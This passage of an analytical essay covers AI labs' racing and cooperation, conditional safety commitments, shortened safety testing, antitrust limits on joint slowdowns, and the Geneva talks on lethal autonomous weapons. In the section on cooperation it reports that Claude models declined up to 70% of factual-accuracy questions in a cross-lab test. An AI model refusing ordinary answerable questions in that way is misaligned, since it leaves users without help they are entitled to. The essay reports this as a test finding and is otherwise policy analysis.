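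The first two promises may soon matter, if they don't already. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy by November 2026. The same month, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That would not settle the matter, because Anthropic had specified in July that progress must actually accelerate, so AI merely keeping the overall pace from falling would not count.

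### Does a conditional commitment satisfy Principle 5?

Each company wrote its own clause without any rival's agreement, so neither clause amounts to active cooperation. OpenAI's clause is a plan for what to do after cooperation has failed. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite reflects an actual failure of cooperation, because the company gave up a promise, saying that others would not match it.

But Appendix A is also an offer to rival developers. In an assurance game, a developer that publicly promises to match its rivals' care gives them a reason to be careful. The offer would be more effective if OpenAI, Google and other developers made the same one and outsiders could check who was keeping it.

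Williams and Freund pointed out that Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection, which it could lower if rivals did not keep up. It now starts lower and will go higher only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The two were at first "rather negative" about the rewrite but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They valued its regular risk reports but feared that other companies would weaken their own promises without offering anything in return. They also argued that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

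Anthropic's lobbying has drawn criticism on this point. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, discusses a draft AI bill by the company that had leaked in October. He thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. He considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but inadequate, and thinks the company may be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires. Amodei wrote a month later that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards and leave states free to go further in most areas.

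*The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, is harsher. It accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while racing to build AI that improves itself. "Quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic announced the February rewrite and published its reasons, but Anthropic did weaken its pledge to pause.

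### Evidence of corner-cutting

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models, down from months. People familiar with the work attributed the change to competitive pressure. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one recalled that they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI said automated tests had made its checks more efficient and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

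Both accounts could be partly true. Automation can shorten a test without weakening it, and the framework that OpenAI published a few days later says that more frequent releases require tests that can keep up. But automated tests don't easily replace people spending months looking for problems that nobody has thought of yet. A comparison with earlier practice, backed by insiders' accounts of the motive, is about the strongest public evidence of corner-cutting one can expect, but it isn't proof.

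OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 that month without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a new model. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get one. The day after the release, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its safety findings "with each frontier model release". Omitting the system card was consistent with that policy, but OpenAI decides which models count as frontier models.

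People inside Anthropic share the worry about racing. A researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Key staff who stayed at the company publicly endorsed the view that the industry might be racing towards catastrophe, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Their endorsement is evidence that they take the danger seriously, but not that Anthropic skipped any particular test.

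### Evidence of cooperation and restraint

In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and standards. Amazon and Meta joined the following year, and in 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This is close to the cooperation described in Principle 5, but the Forum cannot make a member delay a release.

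In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models declined up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, whereas OpenAI's reasoning models answered more but made more mistakes. Each company let its main competitor look for faults and publish them, an unusually direct form of cooperation. But the models were already on sale, so the tests could not have stopped a hasty release.

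Competition can also spread good practice. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have now followed Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. This probably works best for practices that recruits can see and rivals can adopt without much sacrifice, and is less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of progress.

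According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic recently delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

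Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted less than a quarter of the lower figure. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 km/h when he ought to stop. Still, losing six weeks is a real sacrifice when rivals are a few months behind, and Anthropic accepted it without waiting for them. This is evidence against the idea that competition makes any restraint by one company impossible.

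### What competition law allows

Some of the cooperation that would help most may be illegal. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn price fixing and deals between rivals to limit output, and they weigh the effects of most other agreements case by case. Sharing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour, or a warning about a security flaw, is unlikely to cause legal trouble. An agreement to delay new models looks much more like a limit on output.

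A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Courts and regulators have good reason to be suspicious, because rivals can also agree to do too little. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies could similarly agree on a low safety standard.

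A company that slows down alone, or publishes its own conditional commitment, runs much less legal risk than one that agrees with competitors to slow down. This may be one reason such commitments are popular. But in September 2026, soon after Amodei called for a slower pace across the industry, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

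AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and relief from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

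The companies may not need such a broad exemption. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already offers several routes to joint safety work, with varying degrees of protection and oversight. He seems right about shared tests and incident reports. For an agreed slowdown, a law setting the same limit for everyone would be safer than a private deal and would also bind companies that refused to join.

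### Proposals for joint limits

FLI proposed such a slowdown in an open letter in March 2023. It asked all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. Critics objected that a pause would hold back innovation and give an advantage to anyone who continued. No leading lab announced a pause. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company, xAI, within four months.

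In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the dangers of the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are capable enough to misbehave in instructive ways. He proposes three steps: giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, setting common limits among companies in democracies, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic has taken the first step on its own, and that step could supply the evidence about rivals that Appendix A requires.

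Compliance with a coordinated pause would be hard to verify across borders. When Anthropic called for the option of such a pause in June 2026, it warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", Quartz (2026) reported. That same week, OpenAI argued instead that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

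On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree to cap how far AI may exceed human ability and to show adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested basing limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, 2026). A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would bar labs from going below a set value without stronger safeguards.

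A lab could stay within such a limit while its models became more dangerous. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error on set tasks, can make it much better at writing software or planning an attack without making it better at predicting text. The limit would also give labs a reason to rely more on this kind of training.

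## The campaign to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons

FLI was campaigning against autonomous weapons well before it drafted Principle 18. At an international AI conference on 28 July 2015, researchers released the open letter that FLI hosts. A copy from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2015) gives an early count of 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from AI and robotics researchers. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, AI professor Stuart Russell, Hassabis, Musk, Tallinn and Tegmark.

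The letter's signatories called a military AI arms race "a bad idea" and wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons to prevent it. Principle 18 repeats this judgement but does not call for a ban. When Conn asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio about the principle in 2017, he pointed to the letter, which he said "says it all". Dan Weld's complaint that the principle has no "operational form" applies less to the letter, which at least included a proposal for governments.

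### The argument of the 2015 letter

The signatories argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no expensive or scarce raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply. They warned that if any major power pushed ahead with developing them, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable", and the weapons would then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. They argued that a ban could prevent this because scientists had already supported successful treaties against chemical and biological weapons, nuclear weapons in space, and blinding lasers.

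The claim about materials has held up well. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), Anna Hehir of FLI says some autonomous weapons are "easy to purchase or even to create", including for criminal groups. But their low cost also makes a ban harder to enforce. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, whereas an army might make a remotely piloted drone autonomous by changing its software.

FLI dramatised the danger from terrorists in *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film it released with Russell in November 2017. In the film, swarms of palm-sized drones use face recognition to hunt down and kill politicians and students. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, objected that the plot assumed governments would mass-produce such drones, fail to guard them and find no defence against them. His objection applies more to an attack by thousands of drones than to the murder of one politician,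 which might take only one drone. Armed drones have spread beyond the great powers. In Sudan, where the army is fighting a paramilitary force, drones caused 80% of civilian deaths this year, according to UN figures cited by NPR, although humans still control them remotely.

### Is it an arms race?

The prediction that other countries would follow a leader is harder to test, because armies want these weapons for several reasons. One is rivalry. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2015 that new military technologies were "aimed at ensuring a continued military edge over China and Russia". Conn reports that the Pentagon sought $12 billion to $15 billion for AI and autonomous weapons in its 2017 budget. Another reason, seen in the war in Ukraine, is that jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish its attack alone is useful even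 if the enemy has no such drones.

Fear of a rival also discourages restraint. At a 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of 85 countries signed a non-binding declaration on human control, and the United States and China declined, BTW Media reported. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. The article describes a fear of accepting limits that a less conscientious enemy could exploit. But that fear fits an assurance game equally well, in which case reliable inspections might be enough to persuade governments to accept limits.

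Scharre doubts that military AI competition is an arms race. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) finds that military spending on AI is too low to meet the strict definition. In a classic arms race, such as the one between Britain and Germany to build battleships before the First World War, rivals' military spending grows abnormally fast. AI accounts for a small share of defence budgets. Scharre considers it a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a battleship, and armies also use it for tasks such as maintenance and sorting images.

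Scharre's argument concerns military AI as a whole, so it doesn't settle whether there is a race in the narrower class of weapons that Principle 18 covers. Budget shares are a poor guide to cheap weapons. At an assumed $5,000 each, 10,000 drones would cost $50 million, less than one modern fighter jet. Scharre also wrote before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), declared that a race towards greater autonomy in weapons was "already well underway", according to Fortune's *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026). Both were calling for a treaty, and neither gave spending figures. They are probably right under the looser definition, in which each side arms because the other does.

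Scharre also warns that armies that believe they are racing may shorten their tests and field unsafe systems, and that faster fighting could be harder to stop. Shortening tests is the kind of corner-cutting Principle 5 describes, and it could happen whether or not "arms race" is the right name for the competition.

### What armies have deployed

By 2025, FLI had counted about 200 autonomous weapon systems deployed in Ukraine, Africa and the Middle East, according to KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*. This seems to be the number of types of system rather than individual weapons, since FLI's data also showed that Russia had deployed some 3,000 Veter drones, which can detect and attack targets by themselves.

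Observers disagree about how often such weapons attack without a human decision. As of August 2026, the UN and the ICRC had not confirmed any battlefield use. Yet the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality". Activists say armies have sometimes, but not widely, used drones that strike independently, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

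Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. The ICRC's definition covers any weapon that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention, which could include a missile-defence system that FLI's narrower 2018 definition excludes. A Veter can attack without a human decision, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a soldier chose its target. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports Tegmark's remark in November 2026 that "Slaughterbots are already here". This is true of what the technology can do but goes further than the evidence about its use.

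AI that recommends targets to people is much more common. Bot Mutiny, summarising *The Guardian*, reports that Israel and the United States have used it in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. The US military reportedly wants to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Principle 18 does not apply if a person approves each target, but at that speed approval could become a formality unless many people share the work.

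### The Pentagon's case for existing law

A Pentagon spokesperson told Reuters in 2025, "We have not been convinced that existing law is insufficient", and added that autonomous weapons might endanger fewer civilians than conventional ones. International humanitarian law already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid excessive harm, whatever weapons they use. In November 2026 the United States argued for non-binding guidance instead of a treaty, because states could revise guidance as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

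The Pentagon may be right about individual strikes, since a machine doesn't panic or take revenge. But safer strikes could still kill more civilians overall. If autonomous weapons halved civilian deaths per strike but tripled the number of strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half. The 2015 signatories similarly warned that replacing soldiers with machines would make it easier to go to war.

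Toby Walsh, who led the work on the letter, told Conn in 2017 that armies would begin with "stupid AI" that could not tell combatants from civilians. Image recognition has improved much since then, so his objection now applies more to cheap systems than to the best ones. ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds objects even to accurate machines. She told NPR that letting an algorithm decide who lives and dies is wrong in itself, and that nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law.

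Humanitarian law also doesn't address the letter's main concern, an arms race. It governs how armies fight but doesn't limit how many lawful weapons they build. As Weld's objection implies, a government could make its weapons more accurate to protect civilians, and its rival might still respond by building more.

### The 2018 pledge and company policies

In July 2018 FLI announced a pledge not to take part in or support work on lethal autonomous weapons. Conn reported that more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed it, including Google DeepMind, Hassabis and Musk. Tegmark praised the signatories for carrying out a policy that politicians had failed to adopt.

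Google had made its own, broader promise a month earlier not to design AI for weapons, including those under human control, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. It deleted that promise in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the accompanying post, which referred to global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. The deletion did not itself break the 2018 pledge, which DeepMind would break only by supporting work on lethal autonomous weapons. But it shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise about weapons once it sees AI as a contest between countries.

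A year later, the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, demanded that Anthropic drop a similar promise and let the military use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree, and threatened to label it a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic refused, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night, saying that the terms kept people responsible for the use of force.

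Anthropic kept its restriction, although this did the company some harm, but its reasons differed from those behind the pledge. Amodei argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and accepted that they might one day be important for national defence. The pledge's signatories consider it wrong to let a machine decide to kill, however reliable it is. Tegmark responded to the ultimatum by saying that people's safety and rights should not depend on "a company's internal policy", and asked lawmakers to write such limits into law.

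### Consensus in Geneva

Governments have discussed limits on lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties. The CCW is a framework to which countries add protocols on particular weapons, and each protocol binds only the countries that join it. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The latest protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

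The most relevant precedent in the letter is the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before armies had used it. By May 2026, 111 countries had joined the protocol. But armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much, whereas they increasingly value autonomy in drones. The confidence in a ban expressed in the letter therefore looks less justified now than it did in 2015.

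In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. The experts agreed on these elements in September 2026. They include a responsible human chain of command, limits on the types of target and the area and duration of an attack, and a way to deactivate the weapon where feasible. Diplomats said the United States and Russia had sought late changes and deletions (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The ICRC complained that the final text left out a widely supported ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict.

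Most countries then wanted to go further. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations", according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The vote showed broad agreement that countries should negotiate limits. Whether they can is the harder question, because a single objection in the CCW can block a decision that most countries support. Selman had made the same distinction about avoiding the arms race itself.

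### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with three rival plans for the experts' next task. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty within about a year. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador chairing one of the conference's committees, proposed taking two years. The United States wanted five years to write voluntary guidance.

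| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | A draft binding protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A draft binding protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument whose legal status remains open | 2028 | 10 a year |

By mid-conference, 98 countries supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia and the United States opposed binding rules. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted them, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

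Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, so the talks continued informally. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened. On Friday afternoon, countries were discussing negotiations on a "framework protocol". This became a "protocol", and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its delegates were said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

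Løvold, who writes for an advocacy group that supports a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats quoted by *The Guardian* accused Russia of deliberate filibustering but described the Americans as looking for a compromise. A Brazilian diplomat told *Politico* that the countries that wanted a treaty gave way in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

Under the new mandate, the experts will draft an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons. They will also recommend its legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. They will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and report to the parties' meeting in 2028.

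Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that the glass could look half full or half empty. Tegmark complained that states had settled for more talk "for the 14th year", even though the weapons already "enable atrocities". Tegmark's reading is more convincing, because the experts must still agree by consensus on both the text and its legal form, so Russia or the United States can block a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026. Nakamitsu still has a point, because the experts will now write the instrument itself rather than just its elements, and they will finish sooner than the United States proposed.

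### A treaty outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that countries serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW. Amnesty International UK reported that campaigners had already considered this after the previous Review Conference failed in 2021. It cited the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, which supportive governments negotiated outside the CCW. The General Assembly could also start negotiations, since it decides by majority vote.

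This route would avoid the Russian and American vetoes, but neither country would be likely to join the resulting treaty. 日本時事新聞 points out that Japan would then have to obey rules that did not bind its neighbours Russia, China and North Korea. Such a treaty might still make the weapons less acceptable and discourage companies from selling them, but countries might leave it if they felt threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined.
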